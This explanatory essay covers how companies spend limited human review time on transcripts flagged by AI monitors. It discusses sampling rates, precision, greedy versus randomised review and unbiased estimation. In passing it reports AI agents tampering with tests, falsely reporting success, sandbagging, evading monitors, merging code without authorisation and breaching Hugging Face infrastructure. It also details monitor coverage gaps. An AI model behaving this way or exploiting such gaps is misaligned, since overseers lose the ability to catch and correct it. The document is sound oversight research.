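# How to spend a fixed human review budget on flagged AI transcripts

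## How flagged transcripts reach a human reviewer

Companies that run AI models at scale keep a transcript of each session, which contains the prompts, the model's replies, any commands or other tools it ran and, if the company logs it, the reasoning the model wrote before answering. They use other AI models in monitors, which are automated systems that score transcripts for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. A monitor flags any transcript that scores above a set threshold. Some flagged transcripts go to a person, who decides whether anything bad happened and what to do about it. Most are never reviewed, because there are many more than people can read. The company therefore has to decide how to allocate its reviewers' time, much as a tax office decides which returns to audit.

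A transcript may be flagged because a user wants help with a crime, or because the model itself misbehaves, for instance by deleting a failing test and then reporting success. Most of the public detail concerns misbehavior by the model, and it comes from AI developers monitoring the agents (models that carry out long tasks by running commands) that their own staff use. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, calls this offline monitoring, meaning that the check happens after the agent has acted. GovAI knows of only two companies that have published anything about it, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the available figures cover just those two firms and mostly their internal traffic. A team monitoring millions of outside customers would have more transcripts to check, and some of those customers would be trying to avoid detection.

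### The pipeline, step by step

Logging is the first stage, and later stages can't make up for a gap in it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* concerns one such gap. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of flags, so nothing from those chats could reach a reviewer.

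Then the company decides how much of the logged traffic to monitor. Running a capable model over every session costs money. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a monitor on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For more than 90% of employees it ran on at least 10% of code edits and shell commands, and true coverage was higher, since each check also took in the earlier actions of the session. By August Anthropic was setting the rate by type of traffic. The commentary on its second Risk Report lists these rates for internal use:

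| Internal traffic | What the monitor receives | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

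At a sampling rate of 0.2%, if each session is sampled independently, a behaviour has to occur in about 350 sessions before there is an even chance that the monitor has processed one of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an extension of offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

The first-stage monitor gives each sampled transcript a suspicion score, which a team can use to rank the transcripts. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), includes the full instructions for one such monitor. They name the behaviour to look for, with examples such as tampering with tests, and require the model to reason about the transcript before estimating, from 0 to 100, the probability that the user would want it flagged. Transcripts that score above a set threshold are flagged.

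Asking for a percentage does not make the score calibrated. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of transcripts that are bad, so that 20% of the transcripts scored 0.2 are bad. A transcript is bad if a competent reviewer with enough time would judge that it contains the harm in question. The only way to check calibration is to have people read transcripts at every score level, including low ones.

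The first stage can also be much cruder than a model reading every word. When Anthropic searched its archives for cases where a model had reached the open internet during testing, it first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public IP addresses and web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a pipeline that starts with activation probes, small classifiers that work on a model's internal numerical state instead of its text. Next come a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human response.

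A second-stage filter tries to remove false positives, the flags on innocent transcripts. In the February pipeline, this filter was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lighter model than the Claude Opus 4.5 that raised the flags. Anthropic had tested the first monitor on constructed attacks, and it flagged between 91% and 100% of them, depending on the set. Anthropic had not tested the filter this way, so, as GovAI points out, outsiders cannot tell what fraction of such attacks would reach a human reviewer. Suppose the monitor flags 91% of attacks, the filter passes 90% of those, and people open one in ten of whatever remains. Only the first of these rates has been published. Together, they would mean that a person reads about 8% of the attacks.

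A summarising tool, also built on Sonnet 4.5, condenses the transcripts that remain after filtering. An AI control researcher (a specialist in keeping models safe even if they are trying to cause harm) reads the summaries and a small number of whole transcripts. The summaries let the researcher cover many more transcripts in the same time, but a researcher who reads only a summary will miss anything odd that the model left out.

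In the last step, escalation, whoever finds a bad transcript has to persuade colleagues to investigate, fix or report the problem. Anthropic said it was more likely to staff a large effort for a major observed problem, and less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. It had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misbehaving model. The value of finding a transcript therefore varies, because the same transcript may lead to a large effort or no action.

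### How little of it people read

The bottleneck is clearest in the February figures. Each week, the monitor produced on the order of 10,000 positives and the researcher read on the order of 20 transcripts, or about one for every 500 positives. That ratio is rough because one transcript may account for several positives. The filter also removed an unpublished number of positives before anyone chose what to read, so a transcript that survived it had a better than one in 500 chance of being read. By August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the pipeline was surfacing about 50 transcripts a week for manual review. That would be one for every 200 positives, even if the number of positives had stayed at the February level.

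In March 2026, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitoring covered tens of millions of transcripts and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, with no real conversation at the highest severity level. That averages about 46 moderate alerts a week, close to Anthropic's 50. The alerts went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams. Many of them came from red-teaming, in which staff attack their own systems as a test.

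Both numbers are about what a small team can handle, and that probably explains why they are similar, rather than either company's misbehaviour rate. A company that sets its alert threshold to match the available readers is still choosing what to read. It makes that choice in advance, by score, and everything just under the threshold goes unread.

The review budget is the number of transcripts or hours of reading that people can give in a period. It is small partly because transcripts are long. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation group METR investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had about 1,300 transcripts, which were often millions of tokens (pieces of words) long. Its investigators gave much of the analysis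 to AI agents that they called unreliable, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's archive search passed to its second stage would take more than 750 working years, even at an optimistic ten minutes each.

In one test reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, an automated auditing agent working alone surfaced one of three sabotaging models. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading a subset of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. AI auditors have improved, and people also miss sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), pooled human audits at least partly identified only 17 of 33 sabotage mechanisms, and two recent models each matched that total. Even so, an AI auditor can replace human readers only if there is some reason to rely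 on it, or if the system stays safe when the auditor is unreliable, and establishing either requires human reading at some point.

### False alarms and base rates

Four quantities describe how good a set of flags is. The base rate is the share of transcripts in a pool that are bad. Recall is the share of bad transcripts that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are bad. The false-positive rate is the share of good transcripts that the monitor flags. People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision, which is a serious mistake because a monitor with a low false-positive rate can have very low precision.

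Hall and Thompson's study shows how flagged transcripts reach a human reviewer. It used MALT, a METR (2025) dataset of 10,919 transcripts in which agents running on 21 models did 403 software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled part of it for misbehaviour. METR's best monitors had reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Hall and Thompson reran the test with two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's prompt nearly unchanged and added a second dataset of risky agent behaviour in real use. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the labelling.

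At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging result deserves less weight because most of those cases are artificial. Someone instructed a model to sabotage the task, then edited the instruction out of the model's reasoning. News coverage in November, such as OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, led with a catch rate of about 98% for reward hacking and with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which is a precision of 40%.

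A reviewer who found something bad in 40% of what they opened would be having a very good week. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor, and most real pools contain far less misbehaviour than a dataset built to study it. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose a monitor flags 98% of bad transcripts (r) and 5% of innocent ones (f). If 2% of 100,000 transcripts are bad, it flags 1,960 of the 2,000 bad ones and 4,900 innocent ones, so its precision is 29%. If only one in 10,000 is bad, the same monitor flags about ten bad transcripts and about 5,000 innocent ones. Its precision falls to 0.2% because bad transcripts are rarer.

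Both base rates are plausible, depending on the behaviour being counted. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe cases of monitor evasion in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe misrepresentation of success at a similar rate. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's monitoring results for one model, gives much lower rates: under 0.01% of completions for getting round restrictions and under 0.0002% for clear dishonesty. The two sets of rates are not really comparable, because a session contains many completions and the lower figures count only what a monitoring pipeline found. Intentional sabotage, if it happens at all, is presumably closer to the lower rates.

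Low precision wastes reviewers' time and may also make them less careful. Anthropic noted that employees who approve Claude Code's commands before they run seem easy to fool, probably because the vast majority of these checks turn up nothing malicious and people stop paying close attention.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested look extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is on average, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of it. The human reading that follows can likewise be good for one purpose and inadequate for another.

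### What a review is for

The obvious purpose of human review is to find harmful transcripts, then close the account, patch the system or withdraw the model. If that is the purpose, a review that finds nothing is wasted, and reviewers should open the transcripts most likely to be harmful.

Reviewers also find kinds of harm that nobody had listed. A monitor looks for what its instructions describe, so even a serious failure may score low if it falls outside that description. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, some failures, the "unknown unknowns", appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. The first example of a new kind of failure is far more useful than the fiftieth example of a known one, because the team can use it to rewrite the monitor's instructions and search for others like it.

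A third use is measurement. A company that wants to tell its board or a regulator how much its monitoring misses needs labels from transcripts that the monitor did not flag as suspicious, and it needs to know how it chose them. Planting constructed bad transcripts in the stream can help with the estimate. Most reviews done for measurement will find nothing, and the estimate has to count those reviews too.

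Finally, review can deter misconduct. In the standard economic account, people refrain from misconduct when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if the penalty is heavy enough. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, apply this to AI agents, whose penalties the developer can write into the training objective. In their model, rare audits deter every type of agent, provided that the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn in advance which actions will be audited. They also find that when auditing is stronger, the violations that still occur are better hidden. Unlike the other purposes of review, deterrence works through what the agent or user expects. A team that finds almost no violations cannot tell from its records whether it is deterring them or missing them.

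These purposes draw on the same review hours. The transcript most likely to be bad is usually of a familiar kind, so the team learns little from reading it about what the monitor misses.

### A week with 200 reviews

Suppose a company's models produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week, its monitor flags 10,000 of them, and its reviewers can read 200. That is one review for every 50 flags, which is generous beside Anthropic's figures. The numbers are invented, and they include something no real team would have, the true count of bad transcripts at each level of suspicion:

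| Suspicion score | Transcripts | Bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Middle (flagged) | 2,500 | 50 | 2% |
| Low (flagged) | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2% |
| Below the threshold (unflagged) | 990,000 | 20 | 0.002% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 184 | 0.018% |

Ten of the 14 bad transcripts in the low band are of a kind that nobody has named yet. The monitor scored them low because its instructions don't describe them.

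By the usual standards this is a good monitor. It flags 164 of the 184 bad transcripts (89% recall), with a false-positive rate just under 1%. But only about one transcript in 5,400 is bad, so precision over the whole flagged pool is 1.6%. The score still sorts the pool well, since a transcript in the high band is 100 times as likely to be bad as one in the low band. For simplicity, we assume that every transcript takes equally long to read, every bad one matters equally, and reviewers never make mistakes. All three assumptions are false in practice. The second is probably the most misleading, because the ten unnamed cases may matter more than a hundred familiar ones.

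The team sees only the scores and what it learns from its 200 readings. This is one-sided feedback, because reviewers learn the truth only about the items they review. Banks have the same problem with loans, since a bank finds out whether an applicant would have repaid only if it lends the money. Suppose the reviewers use all 200 readings on the high band. They will learn that about a fifth of those transcripts are bad, which is a sound estimate of precision for that band. They cannot work out recall, because it depends on the bad transcripts they did not read, and their records don't distinguish those from unread innocent ones. If the company then retrains the monitor on the week's labels, every label comes from a transcript that already scored high. Those labels would not correct the scores of the ten unnamed cases, and similar cases next week would land in the low band again.

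## Reading the most suspicious transcripts first

Greedy review is the simplest way to use the budget. The team sorts the flagged transcripts by suspicion score and reads down from the top until the budget runs out. In the example week, all 200 reads go to the high band, where a fifth of the transcripts are bad, so the reviewers should find about 40. A random 200 from the whole flagged pool would contain about 3.3 bad transcripts, and a random 200 from all traffic would contain about 0.04, or one find every six months.

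Other fields use the same method. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a system for finding errors in datasets that software has extracted from scientific papers. Reviewers read the records from most to least suspicious, which cuts an audit of 10,000 records to a few hundred.

### When greedy review is optimal

The argument for greedy review comes from research on search engines, where it is called the probability ranking principle. Suppose each transcript has some probability of being bad, and the team will read 200 of them. The expected number of bad transcripts among those 200 is the sum of their probabilities. Replacing any transcript in the set with one that has a higher probability raises the sum, so the team can expect to find the most bad transcripts by reading the 200 with the highest probabilities.

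The argument assumes that the probabilities are right, but in practice they never are, as the Stanford NLP Group's *The 1/0 loss case* points out. Greedy review can tolerate some error because it uses the scores only for sorting. A monitor that doubles every probability produces the same reading list as a calibrated one. Calibration matters once a team merges lists from several monitors or weighs the probability of harm against another factor, such as reading time. The dataset-cleaning system merges three checks by dividing each score by that check's flagging threshold and taking the largest result. This puts the scores on one scale, but a 1.5 from one check need not mean the same chance of error as a 1.5 from another.

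A bad ranking can be worse than picking at random. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways of ranking AI answers to financial questions for human review, and measured how many of the models' confident errors each one caught. With a budget to review 20% of the answers, random picks would have caught about 20% of these errors. Rankings based on the models' output caught between 7% and 25%, and rankings based on probes of the models' internal state caught 26% to 40%. A score can therefore work well on average and still push one kind of failure down the list, as happens to the ten unnamed cases in the example week.

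*The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions, and identified the main problem as treating each document independently of the rest. The expected number of finds is the sum of the transcripts' probabilities, whether or not the transcripts are related. But dependence matters if a second copy of the same failure is worth less than the first, or if reading one transcript changes the odds for others. In the latter case, a team should re-sort as it goes, or even plan several reviews ahead.

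Two more assumptions, that every find is worth the same and that this week's reading has no effect on next week's, are both far from true of transcripts.

### When some finds are worth more than others

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking AI answers by what a review would achieve:

review value = r × c × h / q

Here r is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could correct it (from 0 to 1), h is how much the error matters and q is how long the review takes. Greedy review is the special case where c, h and q are the same for every item. Differences in review time alone can reverse the order in which transcripts should be read. A transcript with a 20% chance of being bad that takes ten minutes to read yields an expected 1.2 bad transcripts per hour of review, while one with a 50% chance that takes two hours yields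 0.25.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and each of the others contained one of five kinds of deliberate error, such as a changed number or an exaggerated scope. The researchers set c and h by hand for each kind. A changed number had a low h and the highest c, because a reviewer can copy the right figure from the source. An exaggerated scope had a c of 0.09 and twice the h of a changed number. Every review used the same amount of the budget, which covered 144 answers.

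Ranking by risk and ranking by review value found almost the same number of wrong answers, about 142 and 144. But about 43 of the errors found by risk were repairable from the available evidence, compared with about 102 of those found by review value. Ranking by risk left 88.1% of all wrong answers uncorrected, and ranking by review value left 71.6%.

Some of that gain is built into the test, because the kind of error largely determines both c and whether a repair counts. When the researchers raised the hand-set factors behind c by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The value ranking also left every exaggerated-scope error unread, and the severity-weighted share of unread errors rose from 54.9% to 66.8%. That would be a bad trade in transcript review. If a user asks for malware, the company can simply close the account, but ambiguous signs that a model is hiding its aims may have no obvious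 remedy. A formula that rewards easy remedies would rank those signs lower.

Evidence from other fields on targeting by benefit is mixed. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) found that one hospital programme seemed less effective for patients at higher predicted risk, so treating the riskiest first would have wasted places. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compared targeting by benefit with targeting by risk, using data from five randomised trials of grants to poor families, job training, class sizes and two medical treatments. Targeting by benefit clearly did better when the researchers simulated accurate estimates of benefit by letting the model see part of the outcomes in advance. In most of the trials, the real data were too poor to produce such estimates.

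Risk can also be a good stand-in for benefit. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would avert the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

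Monitoring teams probably know less about the benefit of a review than any of these researchers did, so they can use only rough weights, giving more weight to severe harms and less to slow reads and problems that someone is already fixing. Even with such weights, teams will not assign many readers to the low band. Suppose each of the ten unnamed cases is worth ten familiar finds. A random read in the low band is then worth about 0.015 familiar finds, against 0.2 in the high band. For the two kinds of read to be equally valuable, each unnamed case would have to be worth about 140 familiar finds.

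### When transcripts arrive one at a time

Sorting a week's flags means waiting until the end of the week. Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources*, measured what an inspector loses by having to decide on each item as it arrives. Their data were more than a million online purchases, of which 3.5% were fraudulent, arriving at about 3,200 a day. The inspector could check up to a fifth of a day's expected purchases. They compared four rules:

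| Rule | How it selects | Share of fraud found |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Waits until the day ends, then takes the highest scores | The most any rule could find with these scores |
| Dynamic threshold | Takes an item if it scores above a bar that moves during the day | Within 0.01 of batch |
| Static threshold | Takes an item if it scores above a fixed bar, until the budget runs out | Within 0.05 of batch |
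| Random | Ignores the scores | Equal to the share of purchases inspected |

A static bar that is too low uses up the budget on the morning's purchases, and one that is too high leaves inspections unused. The best static bar for a budget of 5% is the score that 5% of purchases exceed. The dynamic bar depends on the time and how many inspections remain. It is higher when few are left and falls to zero as the day ends, because an unused inspection is worth nothing afterwards.

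Offline monitoring allows batch selection because transcripts remain available, but the delay matters if the user or agent is still active. These results suggest that a team can react immediately and lose very little, although both thresholds depend on scores following the same pattern as on past days. A newly released model could shift the scores overnight, and a static threshold would then let through far too many transcripts or almost none. The fraud rate is less of an obstacle to applying the results to transcripts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also tested a version with 1.5% fraud, close to the 1.6% precision of the flagged pool in the example week, and the dynamic rule still came close to the theoretical maximum at very small budgets.

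### How greedy review spoils the training data

Many teams use reviewers' decisions to improve the monitor. The dataset-cleaning system, for example, feeds them back as labels. Greedy review makes this feedback one-sided, a problem machine-learning researchers also call selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical statisticians have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, the results give a distorted picture of the preliminary test's accuracy.

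Statisticians can often correct for uneven sampling if every item had some chance of selection. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) states this as a formal condition. A fixed cut-off violates it because everything below the cut-off has no chance of being selected. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail for this kind of data even if the analyst has all the information the original decision-makers had.

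Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, use a small example to prove how bad the result can be. Every item is positive. Nine-tenths are of one type and a tenth are of another. The model has a single adjustable number, which raises the score of the rare type and lowers the score of the common type by the same amount. Trained on all the labels, the model sets this number to zero and scores both types alike. If labels exist only for items above the threshold, the model trains only on the rare type, which pushes the number as high as it can go. The model then gives the lowest possible score to nine-tenths of the positives, even though the items haven't changed and every label is correct. Real monitors have far more than one adjustable number, so the example proves that retraining can go this wrong, but not how often it does.

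Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, ask under what conditions an insurer that chooses which claims to investigate will eventually learn what fraud looks like. In their model, a claim with measured characteristics x is fraudulent with probability g(x'θ), where θ contains an unknown weight for each characteristic and g turns the weighted sum x'θ into a probability. The insurer starts with a prior belief about θ, investigates one claim at a time and updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each result. A selection strategy is a rule for choosing the next claim based on past results. It is consistent if the insurer's belief converges to the true θ as investigations continue.

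In particular, they compare the most-likely strategy with the randomised most-likely strategy. The first uses the insurer's current average estimate of θ to predict each claim's probability of fraud, then investigates the claim with the highest prediction. This is greedy review with a budget of one. The second draws a claim at random, with chances proportional to the predicted probabilities. A claim with a prediction of 0.4 is twice as likely to be drawn as one with 0.2, and every claim with a prediction above zero has some chance.

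In the main simulation, claims had two characteristics, each between 0 and 1, and both true weights were 1. The insurer initially believed the weights were about 2 and 1. Revelas and colleagues ran each strategy 50 times, with 1,000 investigations per run. The most-likely strategy always chose claims with both characteristics at 1. The results for those claims depend only on the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit them as well as 1 and 1 do. The estimates settled on wrong values, and more investigations of the same kind could not have corrected them. The randomised strategy investigated a variety of claims, and its estimates settled on the true weights.

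Revelas and colleagues prove that the insurer can apply Bayes' rule or maximum likelihood as though it had picked the claims at random, so long as its choices depend only on what it has already observed. They also prove that a strategy is consistent if an infinite sequence of its results would determine θ. They conjecture a practical test for this, which is roughly that the investigated claims keep varying in every direction, so that the effects of any two weights can be separated. They have not proved that the randomised strategy is consistent, and they leave that to future work.

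The simulation also makes greedy review look worse than it would be in practice, because it assumes that a claim of every possible kind is always available. Even if 200 real transcripts all score high, they vary in many other ways, so the team will learn something from reading them about what separates real harm from false alarms among high-scoring transcripts, but very little about low-scoring ones.

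The example week gives an idea of what randomising would cost. If the scores are calibrated, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy for 200 reads | High band | Middle band | Low band | Expected finds | Expected unnamed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 200 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| In proportion to score | 122 | 61 | 17 | 26 | 0.02 |
| Random from flagged pool | 10 | 50 | 140 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

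Drawing transcripts in proportion to score loses 14 of the 40 finds, but it gives the team labels from every band, which it can use to check and retrain the monitor. The team would still see an unnamed case only about once in 40 weeks. This kind of random sampling helps improve how a monitor weights the signs of trouble it already uses, but it is a poor way to discover new ones.

### Feedback loops from counting finds

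Even without retraining a model, a team can distort its view of where problems occur by sending reviewers back to wherever they found the most last time. Ensign and colleagues analysed the same problem in policing in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). Some police forces use software that forecasts crime from past records and sends patrols where it predicts crime, and the crimes those patrols discover then go into the records.

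The model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day, the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the area of that colour. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When both areas have the same crime rate, each area's share of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. When a patrol discovers crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually receives every patrol.

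If we ignore chance and start with one ball of each colour, the 11% area receives nine-tenths of the patrols only after tens of billions of discoveries. For any real police force, the starting balls would matter much more than the one-point difference. But with rates of 20% and 2%, like those of the high and middle bands, the same arithmetic gives the area with the higher rate nine-tenths of the patrols after about a dozen discoveries.

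The urn model goes wrong because it counts finds without allowing for how often the police visited each area. Random selection does not prevent this, since the police in the model already choose areas by drawing balls at random. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each find with a probability equal to its area's share of visits. If an area receives 90% of the visits, only a tenth of its finds are kept, and the balls settle at the ratio of the true rates, 11 to 10. Crimes reported by residents reach the records without a patrol, but they only partly correct the feedback loop. Complaints from users or outside researchers could help in a similar way in transcript review. A monitoring team can avoid the error by recording finds per transcript read for each category of harm, instead of total finds.

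According to *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019), Chicago also lowers the risk of a loop by using its model only to decide the order of food inspections, so every establishment eventually gets one. Transcript reviewers cannot copy this, because they will never reach the end of the list. According to the same analysis, inspectors do not see the risk scores, but they may guess that an establishment early in the schedule is suspect and judge it more strictly. Reviewers who read from the top of a sorted list have the same problem, because they know how suspicious each transcript is supposed to be. Shuffling the day's selection and hiding the scores would be an easy way to reduce this bias.

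### What defenders of greedy review can answer

Much of the case against greedy review assumes that the monitor learns from the reviews, but a good monitor may hardly need to. Many current monitors are general-purpose models following written instructions. Hall and Thompson's strong results on reward hacking, for instance, came from running newer models with an old prompt, without retraining them on reviewers' labels. A company can also test a monitor on constructed attacks without diverting any reviews from the high band. This answer is convincing for known kinds of harm, but less so for the unnamed cases, which nobody would think to construct. Teams also use review results to set thresholds, tune the second-stage filter and judge whether the monitor works, and a steady 40 finds a week would look like success even if the monitor were missing other harms.

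Reviewers can reduce repeated finds by grouping near-duplicate transcripts and reading at most three from each group. Suppose 60 of the 100 bad transcripts in the high band come from one account running the same script. Greedy review would use about 24 reads on them. The limit of three frees about 21 of those reads, and the team still learns about the script. Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, give a more principled version for search engines. When the aim is to find at least one relevant document, they choose each new document as if all those already chosen were irrelevant. This makes near-copies less likely to be chosen, and in their tests it found at least one relevant document more often than ranking by probability did. Their reason for wanting variety also applies to monitors. If the model of relevance is wrong, it will be wrong "over and over again" down the whole list. With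 either method, reviewers still read mostly transcripts that the monitor scores fairly high, and few from the low band.

The most serious objection to exploration is that it leaves harmful transcripts unread. Moving 20 of the 200 reads from the high band to random transcripts in the low band loses four expected finds and gains 0.04. If those four show users getting help with an attack, the team is learning at the risk of harm to other people. A team that can't say what it would do differently with the new labels should keep reading the most suspicious transcripts first. The OSHA study shows the benefit of random selection. Because OSHA had allocated some of its inspections at random, Johnson and colleagues could estimate how many more injuries better targeting would avert.

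## Random and seeded reviews: measuring what was missed

A team that reads from the top of the list finds about 40 bad transcripts in the example week, but it can't tell from its records that it left another 144 unread. To estimate that number, the team has to read some transcripts that look harmless, chosen at random. The selection can favour suspicious transcripts, as long as every transcript has some chance of being picked and the team knows that chance, which statisticians call the inclusion probability.

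### Weighting each find by its chance of being read

Suppose the lottery had a 1 in 50 chance of picking a transcript, and that transcript turned out to be bad. The team counts it as 50 bad transcripts because, at those odds, the lottery skips an average of 49 transcripts for each one it picks.

In symbols, let yᵢ be 1 if transcript i is bad and 0 if it is innocent, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability. Then

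estimated number of bad transcripts = sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over the transcripts read.

Transcript i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and adds yᵢ / πᵢ when it does, so its average contribution is πᵢ × yᵢ / πᵢ = yᵢ. The sum of these averages over all transcripts is the true total. This result doesn't depend on the monitor's scores, so the estimate is unbiased (right on average over many repeated lotteries) even if the monitor is poor. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) credits this method, called inverse probability weighting, to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

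In the example week, a team might split its 200 reads like this:

| Band | Transcripts | Reads | Inclusion probability | Each find counts as | Expected finds | Average contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 100 | 1 in 5 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Middle | 2,500 | 50 | 1 in 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Low | 7,000 | 25 | 1 in 280 | 280 | 0.05 | 14 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 25 | 1 in 39,600 | 39,600 | 0.0005 | 20 |

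The contributions add up to 184, the true total, but this split finds about 21 bad transcripts instead of 40.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one week. In a typical week, the team finds about 20 bad transcripts in the high band, one in the middle band and none elsewhere, and estimates 150 in total. About one week in 20, it finds a bad transcript in the low band, which raises the estimate by 280. About once in 38 years, it finds one in the unflagged traffic, which raises the estimate by 39,600.

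The standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated lotteries) is about 890 for all traffic, so a single week's figure is useless. For the flagged pool alone, it is about 80, against a true number of 164. If the pool stayed the same for six months, averaging 26 weekly estimates would cut the standard error to about 16, and the team would have a fairly good idea of how much harm in the flagged pool it was leaving unread.

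The inclusion probability has to account for every random selection step, including the company's choice of which traffic to monitor. If the monitor receives 0.2% of some kind of traffic and reviewers read a tenth of the resulting flags, a transcript of that kind that the monitor would flag had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being read, and each find counts as 5,000. The method also fails if reviewers swap a very long transcript for a shorter one, or open one because its summary looked interesting, because the probabilities are then unknown. Transcripts chosen for such reasons are better kept on a separate list and left out of the estimate.

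### How to split the reads between bands

A team that wants the most precise estimate should read more where the band is large and where its transcripts are hardest to predict. If band h has N transcripts and a share p of them are bad, the standard formula, Neyman allocation, gives it reads in proportion to

N × √(p(1 − p)).

When p is small, this is nearly N × √p. A transcript that is 100 times as likely to be bad should therefore have about ten times the chance of being read. For the flagged pool in the example week, the square-root split compares with the policies from the previous section as follows:

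| Policy for 200 reads of flagged transcripts | High | Middle | Low | Expected finds | Standard error (true number 164) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 200 | 0 | 0 | 40 | No estimate possible |
| In proportion to score | 122 | 61 | 17 | 26 | About 90 |
| Random from flagged pool | 10 | 50 | 140 | 3.3 | About 85 |
| In proportion to square root of score | 50 | 79 | 71 | 12 | About 60 |

Random sampling would need nearly twice as many reads to match the precision of the square-root split, and it would still find far fewer bad transcripts. Sampling in proportion to score finds the most bad transcripts of the three methods, but its estimate is no more precise than random sampling's. It reads so few low-scoring transcripts that finding one bad one among them changes the estimated total by more than 400. Tax agencies face the same trade-off because they want both to estimate evasion and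 to collect revenue from audits.

The formula uses the share of bad transcripts in each band, which the team is still trying to learn. A rough guess from scores or earlier weeks is good enough. A wrong guess makes the estimate noisier but not biased, because the team still knows the inclusion probabilities it used.

If the team includes unflagged traffic, the same formula assigns about 168 of the 200 reads to it because there is so much of it. The expected number of finds falls to about two. The standard error is about 375, which is lower than the 960 or so for a random sample of everything but still twice the number the team is estimating.

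### Combining human reads with an AI judge

Kim proposes a way to get more from each human review when an AI judge can rate every item. The team averages the AI ratings over all N items, then uses the human reviews to correct that average. If Xᵢ is the AI rating of item i and Yᵢ is the human one,

estimate = (1/N) × [sum of Xᵢ over all items + sum of (Yᵢ − Xᵢ) / πᵢ over the reviewed items].

If the judge rates everything too leniently, the human reviews reveal the difference between its ratings and theirs, and the second sum adds that difference back. Because the team sets the inclusion probabilities itself, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, though a better judge makes it more precise.

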